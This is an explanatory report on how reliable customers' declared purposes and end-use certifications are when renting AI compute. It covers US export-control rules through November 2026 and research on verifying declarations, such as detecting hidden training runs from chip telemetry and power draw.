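# Customer-declared workload purpose and end-use certifications for rented AI compute: how reliable they are

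## Renting AI compute and declaring its purpose

A declared purpose is a customer's own statement of what it will do with the computing power it rents. Companies that train large AI models often rent specialised chips from a compute provider, a firm that runs data centers and sells access to their machines. The provider, or a government acting through it, may ask the customer who it is, what it plans to run and for whom, and may ask a representative to sign a statement that the answers are true.

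Exporters of weapons and sensitive technology have collected signed statements of this kind for decades. The practice is recent for rented computing and has gone furthest in the United States, mostly through export controls. These rules govern which goods, software and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls for commercial technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

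### How a customer rents a cluster

A training run, the computation that fits a model's parameters to data, can occupy thousands of AI chips for weeks. With current technology the chips have to be close together, and a building full of them needs power, cooling and fast networks. Developers often rent compute because of the upfront cost of such a building and the economies of scale, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could contribute to AI regulation. This service is called Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS).

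A large rental starts with a contract for a number of chips over a period of time. The provider opens an account, sets machines aside, connects them to storage and hands over the login credentials. The customer then works remotely, installing its own software, uploading its training data, starting the run and copying the finished model wherever it wants. A definition that the Commerce Department drafted in 2024 divides the work the same way. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Under that definition, the provider supplies processing, storage and networks, while the customer runs "software that is not predefined" and controls the operating system, the storage and the applications. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets whole physical machines to itself.

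The provider does not normally see the customer's code or data, partly because they sit inside an operating system that the customer controls. Providers also have a commercial reason not to look. Training data, model designs and model weights (the numbers that a training run produces) are among the most valuable things an AI company has, and the company would be unlikely to put them on a provider's machines if the provider routinely inspected them. Large providers spend heavily on keeping customers' data secure, and data protection law restricts what they may do with any personal data it contains.

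Heim and colleagues point out that a provider has, at a minimum, its billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. They think providers could use these to tell a large training run from the everyday operation of a finished model, and to add up how much computation a customer has used. Providers can't answer finer questions, such as what kind of data went into the training, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Purpose is even harder to determine, because two eight-week runs on the same chips can produce similar billing and technical data when one trains a translation system for a publisher and the other trains one for an intelligence service.

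### Four statements in one declaration

A declaration about rented compute usually bundles several answers, and any one of them can be true while the others are false. Suppose a software company in Lisbon rents 4,000 chips for eight weeks. The provider might want to know:

- Who the customer is. The 2024 draft defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider for an account, so here it is the Lisbon company. Behind the company stand its beneficial owners, whom the draft defines as the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent of it.
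- Who the end user is, meaning whoever finally uses the machines. If the Lisbon company resells its eight weeks to a robotics laboratory abroad, the laboratory is the end user, and the provider has no contract with it.
- What the workload is: for example, training an image-recognition model of a stated size between two stated dates.
- Who will receive the resulting model. The laboratory may keep it, or it may have trained it for a parent company or a ministry.

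Providers can check some of these answers much more easily than others. They can compare a company's name and owners with public registers and with the source of the payments. They can see the internet addresses users log in from, though a determined user can disguise them. Billing data shows the size of a workload. The data center has almost no record of who receives the model, because a trained model is a set of files that the customer can later send to a third party without using a rented chip. Governments tend to care most about the end user and the recipient, which are two of the harder answers to check.

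### End-user statements, end-use certifications and officers' signatures

The end-user certificate comes from the arms trade. Before a weapons sale, the government licensing it asks for a document, typically from the buying state's defence ministry, that names the final recipient and often promises not to pass the weapons on without the exporter's consent. The certificate is meant to prevent diversion, in which goods go to a user or place other than the one declared. Export-control authorities later extended the practice to "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses, such as machine tools and computer chips. With that change, the signer went from being a defence ministry to being a company. A ministry that breaks its word puts future arms purchases at risk, but a newly founded trading company may have very little to lose.

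An end-user statement identifies the final user of a controlled item or service. An end-use certification describes what the item or service is for and usually includes a promise not to use it for listed prohibited purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction. A single form often serves as both. In an officer certification, a named senior officer of the company signs to vouch for the contents and may be personally liable if they are false.

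BIS brought these documents into the AI chip trade with guidance in May 2025. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS advised sellers to seek an end-user certification with detailed information and the intended use, and to request a written attestation from the data center receiving the chips. It also advised them to verify the attestation independently if possible, so it evidently did not consider the attestation sufficient by itself.

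### How the idea reached cloud computing

Customer checks for cloud computing also derive from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to verify who their customers are. This duty is known as "know your customer" (KYC), and two US presidents moved to extend it to compute providers.

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), it directed the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. Officials were worried about hackers who rented American servers by the hour, attacked from them and moved on, and not yet about AI.

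Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to propose a rule requiring providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in a public comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that this level excluded the models that existed at the time and would catch the next generation. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible round figure for the hardware of that period, would take about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

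Commerce covered both orders in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024. Each US provider would have had to run a written Customer Identification Program and ensure that its foreign resellers did too. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect names, addresses, the places from which the customer would use the service, the beneficial owners, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses used for access. It would check this information well enough to form "a reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

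That list does not include the purpose of the compute. A separate part of the proposal covered workloads and put the reporting duty on the provider. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's memorandum to clients, explains that a provider would have had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. As in the EAR, "knowledge" covers both actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability, which the authorities may infer from a deliberate refusal to look. The test depended on what the model might be capable of, regardless of what the customer meant to do with it, so a hospital would have triggered the same report as a hacking group training the same model.

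Under the proposal, each provider would have submitted an annual certification to Commerce. The provider would have described how it verified customers and spotted foreign training runs, and attested that it had reviewed and updated its program and counted the customers whose identity it could not verify. These provisions did not require customers to certify anything. A provider could have used a customer's signed statement of purpose to help find out what it had to report, but the statement would have had no other role in these rules.

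Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, but not Executive Order 13984, which he had issued himself. The part of the proposal on identifying customers therefore still has its original basis, but the order that called for the part on reporting large training runs is no longer in force.

Commerce seems to have taken no further action on the proposal. In February 2024 Gibson Dunn thought a final rule was likely within months. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows the public consultation closing on 29 April 2024 and no later step. The rule was still on BIS's regulatory agenda in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). By September 2025 it was missing from the agenda highlights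 in the same trade newspaper's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), although they still included a separate rule on reports about advanced AI models and computing clusters.

The 2024 program does not appear in the 2026 documents either. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed Commerce's agenda for rules affecting international trade and did not list the program among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three priorities for BIS: a new framework for AI exports, copper tariffs and drones. None of these lists is complete, so the program may have been formally withdrawn without appearing in them. Given its absence, though, American providers are very unlikely to have to run the program any time soon.

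### Why governments ask for a purpose

The original concern was cyberattacks. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, BIS believed that foreign hackers were using rented American servers to steal intellectual property, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, and that they might go on to train models that automated such work. The 2024 draft also addressed weapons, defining a "dual-use foundation model" to include models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Heim and Egan add concerns about strategic rivalry with China: military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence operations.

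Export law gives a more technical reason. For years, export controls did not cover the rental itself. Heim and Egan observed in 2023 that Chinese companies could legally rent, through the cloud, chips they were not allowed to buy. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review in 2025 expected that no US export control would restrict renting out compute as such once BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad Biden-era regulation.

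If the rental is lawful in itself, the use and the user decide whether a particular deal needs a license. BIS took this line in a policy of May 2025. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, supplying advanced chips to a compute provider, or supporting one, may require a license when the supplier has knowledge that someone will use them to train AI models for parties in, or with headquarters in, Country Group D:5. That is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. The policy was aimed at military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. Under it, two shipments of identical chips to the same data center could differ in law only because of what a customer meant to train and for whom. (Since 19 November 2026 a further rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim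 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, also requires a license for chips that will serve large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in those countries or Macau.)

The law often depends on facts that the customer knows and the provider cannot observe, and the easiest way for the provider to learn them is to ask. But a customer with a forbidden purpose has the strongest reason to declare a permitted one, and can easily do so. AI chip smugglers have already obtained hardware from sellers by giving false end-user statements. If declarations relied only on customers' honesty, they would screen out almost nobody except the careless.

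Requiring customers to declare a purpose may help in two ways. A customer who declares the size of a training run, the client and the dates has made specific claims that billing records or a later investigation can contradict, and a false answer may be an offence where silence would not have been. How useful these effects are depends on what the form asks, who signs it, what the provider can check and what happens to people who lie.

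## What customers are asked to certify

BIS drafted much of the wording that sellers of AI chips now show customers, but only some of it is binding. In May 2025 it recommended information and assurances for sellers to collect. Since January 2026 it has required certifications from exporters who want it to consider certain chip sales to China on their merits. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, whether a license is needed can depend on who will use a data center's chips, how many they will use and, in one case, for what purpose.

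Most people who sign these statements buy or export chips. The customer who rents the chips and starts the training run is usually one or two contracts further away, so the government gets that customer's answers second-hand, if at all.

### The May 2025 list

The list appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which offers advice to companies that sell AI chips and servers. BIS suggests that a seller obtain:

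- the buyer's name, address, contact details, website and line of business, its role in the deal (purchaser, end user, or a "consignee" that receives the shipment) and, if it is a new customer, a copy of its business license
- what the buyer will do with the chips: use them itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named customer, provide IaaS, or something else that it should specify
- the name and address of the end user, if this is someone other than the buyer and the buyer knows who it is
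- the addresses for delivery and installation
- the location of the buyer's headquarters or those of its ultimate parent company, and the same for the end user
- a list of the items with their export classification numbers
- from a compute provider, an attestation that it is not providing access to advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of parties with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau
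- an attestation that the buyer will comply with the EAR and "flow down" its requirements to its own customers
- a signature, with the signer's name, job title, telephone number, email address and the date.

A compute provider can complete most of this truthfully without disclosing what anyone will train. Under "activity" it chooses IaaS, which describes its own business but not what its customers do. BIS also advises sellers to ask about each transaction's intended end use and to get a promise that the buyer will not pass the chips on for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. But a provider that buys 10,000 chips for general rental may not yet know who will rent them.

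Customers are asked about their ultimate parent company because a Chinese firm can buy through a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) clarified that exporting advanced chips to such a subsidiary has required a license since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is. A false answer about headquarters can therefore conceal that the sale itself needed a license. Even a start-up that truthfully gives Singapore as its head office may leave out that it has wealthy backers in Shanghai.

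The compute provider's attestation is the item on the list closest to a declared purpose. It is broader than the underlying controls in the BIS guidance, which concern models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The attestation covers training for any party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, whatever the model is for. A provider that trains a weather model for a university in Shanghai could not honestly sign it, even if nobody needed a license. This breadth makes the attestation easier to check, because a seller can investigate where a customer is headquartered much more easily than it can judge the military value of a future model. However, the attestation covers only training, so a provider that runs finished models for a Chinese company can sign it truthfully.

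It is also unclear how far the flow-down promise reaches. The buyer promises to pass the requirements on to its customers and to anyone else involved when the items later change hands. This plainly covers someone who buys the servers second-hand, but a provider could read it as excluding customers who rent them over the internet, since they receive no item. On a broader reading, the Lisbon company that rents 4,000 chips would find the requirements in its contract and would have to repeat them in its contract with the robotics laboratory. BIS does not suggest that anyone should send the laboratory's signed answer back to the chip seller.

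BIS asks for the signer's title but sets no minimum rank, so a sales manager's signature would do.

BIS recommends a separate attestation from the data center, affirming that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building has the infrastructure to run the servers. It calls it good practice to visit the site or hire independent auditors to confirm this, and advises extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers. An auditor can check whether a building has enough power and cooling for the chips on order, but would learn very little from the visit about who will log in from abroad a year later.

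Sellers are not required to use this list. BIS presents it as best practice, says it does not mean to replace companies' own certifications, and encourages sellers to consider whether any of the suggestions are worth adding. The prohibitions behind the list are binding, however. A company may not go ahead with a deal if it knows a violation is about to occur, and it may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. BIS adds that a customer's unwillingness to attest may be a red flag, meaning a fact that obliges the seller to inquire further.

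### H200-class chips for China

The certifications in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) have more legal force. Before the rule took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny a license to export advanced AI chips to China or Macau. It now decides case by case for chips that are below limits on both memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory) and Total Processing Performance (TPP), the Export Administration Regulations' measure of computing power. The TPP limit is 21,000. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits.

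To get this treatment, the exporter must supply a set of certifications with its application or commit to supplying them before export. Without them, BIS goes back to presuming denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

Several of the certifications protect American buyers and have nothing to do with the end user. The exporter certifies, for instance, that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States, and shows that the volume going to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. The ones about use are more relevant here:

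- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them.
- It obtains a description of the receiving company's know-your-customer procedures and submits it to BIS.
- It lists every intended remote user that is located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
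- If the receiving company rents the chips out, the exporter verifies that the company will not transfer model weights trained on them to any end user that the license does not disclose, or without BIS's authorisation. It also verifies that prohibited parties will not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The restriction on model weights addresses who receives the finished model, which is what a data center's records show least well. The May 2025 list has no equivalent restriction.

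These certifications still depend on information passed from one party to the next. Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent them to a hospital group and a games studio. The American exporter has no contract with either customer, so it gets their names from the cloud company, or from another party to the deal that knows them, and submits them to BIS under its own certification. The list covers "intended" users at the time of the application. The rule sets out no procedure for updating it when the cloud company finds new customers, although BIS could require updates as a condition of an individual license. The exporter also doesn't have to state what each listed user will train.

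To verify claims about the hardware, BIS requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, to test a sample of the chips and confirm their specifications before each shipment. It requires no such independent check of the list of remote users or the know-your-customer description. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but it does not commit to a particular one. The difference is partly practical, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed before export but cannot test how the chip will later be used in another country.

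### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not treat renting out a computer as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The policy allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

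The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. It is an interim final rule, which means that it has been binding since 19 November 2026 although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS did not write it. The agency's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the authors as the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

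The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a company to get a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or transfer them within a country, if it has knowledge at the time that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips concerned. BIS will review license applications case by case.

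The license requirement now applies even if the exporter knows of no link to weapons or military intelligence, and it covers computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, in BIS's words. A provider could therefore give its chip supplier a truthful attestation that follows the May 2025 pattern, and the supplier could still need a license without either of them noticing. Suppliers will have to ask broader questions about which customers have a parent company in one of these countries and how much capacity those customers have in total.

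Data centers, foreign chip foundries and exporters must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even indirectly. That would cover the Shanghai backers of the Singapore start-up, whom the question about headquarters missed. BIS's summary of the rule requires due diligence but doesn't prescribe a form for customers to sign. The reporting duty in the summary belongs to a separate new license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from that requirement as long as the required reports are made. Exporters will probably keep collecting signed statements anyway, since these are the obvious way to show that they asked.

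A declaration can also be true when signed and wrong a year later, so a provider needs to keep checking it. Suppose a data center in Norway buys chips to serve a Norwegian bank, the bank leaves, and a Chinese carmaker rents 1,000 of them. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer even though no chip has moved, and the data center's owner or operator needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

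Splitting an order between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, which applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

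Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would threaten their supply of new chips. That supply is very important to them because they have to replace their hardware every few years. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims in the rule about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable", so some operators may dispute that they needed permission.

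### How much compute 12,000,000 TPP is

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. Reaching a total of 12,000,000 TPP would take roughly 760 H100s, or about 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP each.

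At full speed, 760 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training runs lose time moving data between chips, so it is reasonable to assume 40 percent of that speed, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a cluster at the threshold could put around 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations into a model. This is a little over 2 percent of the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order, and the cluster would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

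The threshold is therefore low by the standards of the largest models, and a fairly ordinary commercial rental can exceed it. The Lisbon company's 4,000 chips, if they were H100s, would total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. If the robotics laboratory behind the company had a Chinese parent, the chips' supplier would need a license as soon as it knew this. In standard eight-chip servers, 760 H100s draw about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which BIS advised extra scrutiny in 2025.

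TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below 12,000,000 TPP but can perform almost four times as many operations as one that rents 760 for 90 days. A customer willing to train more slowly could produce a sizeable model without lying and without anyone needing a license under § 744.24.

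Computing power is harder to count toward the threshold when there are several customers, because BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" with headquarters in the listed countries and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same data center, they exceed the threshold only if their chips are counted together. Morrison Foerster name the threshold and how to aggregate computing power as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

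### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the models that choose which products, videos or posts to show a particular person. BIS gives those used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Because of this exemption, the declared purpose can decide whether anyone needs a license, even when the customer, building, chips and price are the same. Suppose a data center in Osaka is buying 2,000 H100s to rent to the Japanese subsidiary of an online retailer based in China. The rental is well over the threshold. The supplier needs a license if the retailer will use the chips to train a general-purpose language model, but not if it will use them to rank products for shoppers.

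A customer with a forbidden project can falsely claim the exemption, and a provider that does not look at its customers' code may find the claim hard to contradict. The claim is also plausible because the companies in BIS's examples do run very large recommender systems, though many of them develop language models too. A retailer could honestly state in March that it is renting 2,000 chips for its recommender, then put a chatbot on them in June. To rely on the exemption safely, a data center would need the customer to commit to the exempt use for the whole rental and to report any change.

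A data center that already hosts a Chinese social media company has until the 90-day deadline in February to decide whether that customer's work qualifies for the exemption. Its main evidence may be the customer's own description of the work.

### Rentals that remain outside the rule

The rule does not cover a customer whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both outside the listed countries, unless the customer is obtaining the computing power for a company in one of those countries. It also does not cover rentals below the threshold or rentals of chips too weak to fall under the advanced-chip controls.

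The largest gap appears to be data centers in the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which under the EAR are changes of user or use within a foreign country. A chip that goes from an American factory to a data center in Texas undergoes none of these. One passage in the rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but BIS describes its aim as controlling computing power in foreign data centers, and the BIS press release refers to data centers in third countries. A Chinese company could apparently rent 10,000 chips in Texas without anyone needing the license that this section would require for the same rental in Osaka.

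American providers still have to consider what a customer's model is for. Under the controls that BIS described in May 2025, a US person may need a license to provide any support or service knowing that it may help train a model for a D:5 party, when the model is for military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes. This older, narrower test still applies to a rental in Texas.

### The Remote Access Security Act

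The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let BIS control the rental directly. At present, BIS has to attach its conditions to the movement of a chip or a change in its use. The bill would extend export controls to remote access, which the official summary, reproduced by Congress Docket, describes as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. A chip in Texas is such an item, so BIS could require a license before a foreign customer logged in to it.

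The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, with only Republicans voting against it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). It then went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists in the same committee (*Remote Access Security Act*). Both bills were still there in June 2026. They will lapse unless Congress passes one of them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

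The bill would let BIS require licenses for rentals, but BIS would still have to decide which rentals need one and what the customer must declare to get it.

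## What a stated purpose reveals about a training job

Suppose the Lisbon company writes on its form that it will train a customer-service language model on 4,000 chips for eight weeks and keep the model for its own use. This answer covers the hardware, the software and the company's intentions, and the provider has much better evidence for some of these than for others.

| Part of the declaration | Examples | Evidence in the data center |
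|---|---|---|
| Physical facts | Number of chips, dates, total operations, training or running a finished model | Allocation logs, billing records, power draw, network traffic |
| Technical facts | Type and size of model, kind of training data | Indirect signs, unless the customer shows its code and data |
| Intentions | What the model is for, who will receive it | Almost none |

If the robotics laboratory behind the Lisbon company is working for a foreign ministry, the company can truthfully describe the chips, dates and model on the form but leave out the ministry. Everything the provider can observe will then match the form.

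### Chips, hours and operations

A provider can use its billing and allocation records to estimate a customer's total number of operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud providers, gives the formula:

operations = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves, and it is the hardest term to estimate. If the Lisbon company's 4,000 chips are H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, the total over eight weeks is about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 percent it would be 5.7 × 10²⁴, and at 50 percent 9.6 × 10²⁴. The total can't exceed 1.9 × 10²⁵, the figure for running at full speed the whole time. Under the proposal, the provider would add up all of a customer's jobs and compare the sum with the chip-hours it billed.

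The provider can then compare this total with the model the customer described. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. If the customer declared a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, training would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations, or around 1 percent of what the customer rented.

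The gap could have an innocent explanation. The company may be planning dozens of trial runs, or it may have rented far more compute than it needed. But the provider can now ask about a specific mismatch, which it could not have done if the form had said "AI research".

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that how much compute a customer uses can indicate an AI project's scale and potential risk. This is useful for deciding which customers deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to what the compute is for.

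More exact counts require more cooperation from the customer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes two ways to check a declared number of operations: calculating it from the declared model, data and code, or rerunning parts of the program under measurement. Both would require the customer to make its most valuable secrets available, although the proposal relies on technology that would keep them confidential. Measuring electricity use avoids this problem, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) points out that even a tamper-proof power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared computation took place.

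### Training or running a finished model

The truth of some statements that providers sign depends on whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one (inference). In May 2025, for example, BIS suggested an attestation that covers only training. A provider with a large Chinese customer can truthfully sign it only if the customer sticks to inference.

Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that providers could tell the two apart, but they listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Several groups have since measured how well such methods work, including against people who try to defeat them.

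The methods work because training repeats a distinctive cycle. The chips make predictions, calculate corrections, exchange results with each other and update the model. In a large run, each cycle takes about a second, and power draw drops while the chips are communicating. During inference, the chips don't calculate corrections or update the model, and their workload changes constantly as users' requests arrive and finish.

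In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to identify workloads from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from those in a laptop to those in data-center servers. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a kind not used to train it.

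Software collects chip readings, and whoever controls that software could report false values. In a bare-metal rental, the customer controls it, so the provider would need a separate way to read the chips or would have to measure something outside them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise because the chip is then mostly moving data and draws less power. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. A detector trained on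 three of the disguises caught the fourth at least 99 percent of the time in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it caught 48 to 88 percent, which an extra rule raised to at least 98 percent.

A provider would need many clamps to do this for 4,000 chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one ordinary meter for a whole facility would be enough. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The strongest disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model, so a customer that pays by the chip-hour would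 face a bill roughly two to four times as high.

Given these results, a customer who promises inference but secretly trains a large model for weeks would run a serious risk of detection if someone is measuring. The results are less directly useful to a provider with many tenants, because in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, one dominant job accounted for 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. If the Lisbon company used a tenth of a building, the provider would have to meter the company's share separately.

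A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period would produce about 160 false alarms over eight weeks (16,128 periods) for a customer that never trained anything. A provider would therefore have to combine many readings before drawing a conclusion. Kimpson and colleagues did this over a day and held false alarms to 0.1 percent per run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and finished models use more compute to answer each question. Modern training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the chips then update the model. A customer could therefore spend the whole rental training a new model and still truthfully say that most of its chip-hours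 went to inference.

### Can a provider recognise the type of model?

Ordinary records contain little about what kind of model a customer is working on. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on shared computers, collected about 500,000 job records from one cluster's scheduling system, hoping to learn how fast different models ran. The records included utilisation and whether each job had finished properly, but not the model. The researchers could link only 903 jobs to software like vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Users' job scripts might have identified more, but for privacy reasons the researchers did not search them.

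The exemption for commercial recommender systems in the November 2026 rule is a good test of whether measurements can fill this gap, because a license can depend on whether a workload qualifies. Traditional recommenders and language models make quite different demands on the same chips.

A traditional recommender stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user, product or video. Five billion embeddings of 128 numbers each would total 640 billion parameters and, at two bytes per number, take up 1.28 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s. To predict whether a shopper will click on a pair of shoes, the model might look up 500 embeddings, or one ten-millionth of the table, and pass them through a fairly small neural network. The chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, so their arithmetic units are often idle. Because the table is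 spread over many chips, each chip must constantly fetch entries from all the others.

A standard language model with 70 billion parameters uses all of them for every token. Its training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The chips also communicate in a different pattern, because they must combine the corrections each has calculated for the same parameters. A provider with good data on memory use, arithmetic and network traffic could probably tell the two workloads apart.

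Newer recommenders are much harder to distinguish from language models because many use the same neural-network design, the transformer. In 2024 Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that treats a user's history as a sequence and predicts the next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its quality kept improving as they increased the training compute, which gives companies a reason to train such systems on larger clusters. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, which represents each video as a few tokens and generates recommendations one token at a time. The same year, Google engineers described PLUM, which adapts an already trained language model to recommend YouTube videos.

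Some language models have also become more like recommenders. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and chips often exchange tokens with many other chips so that each token reaches the parameters it uses. This traffic can resemble the exchanges in a traditional recommender.

If a customer has declared a recommender and the chips spend their time looking up entries in enormous tables, that supports the claim. If the chips' activity looks like a transformer's, the customer may be lying, but it could also be training a modern recommender, so this is weaker evidence against the claim. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the exemption by what these systems do, not by their architecture, so even perfect knowledge of a model's architecture might not settle whether it qualifies.

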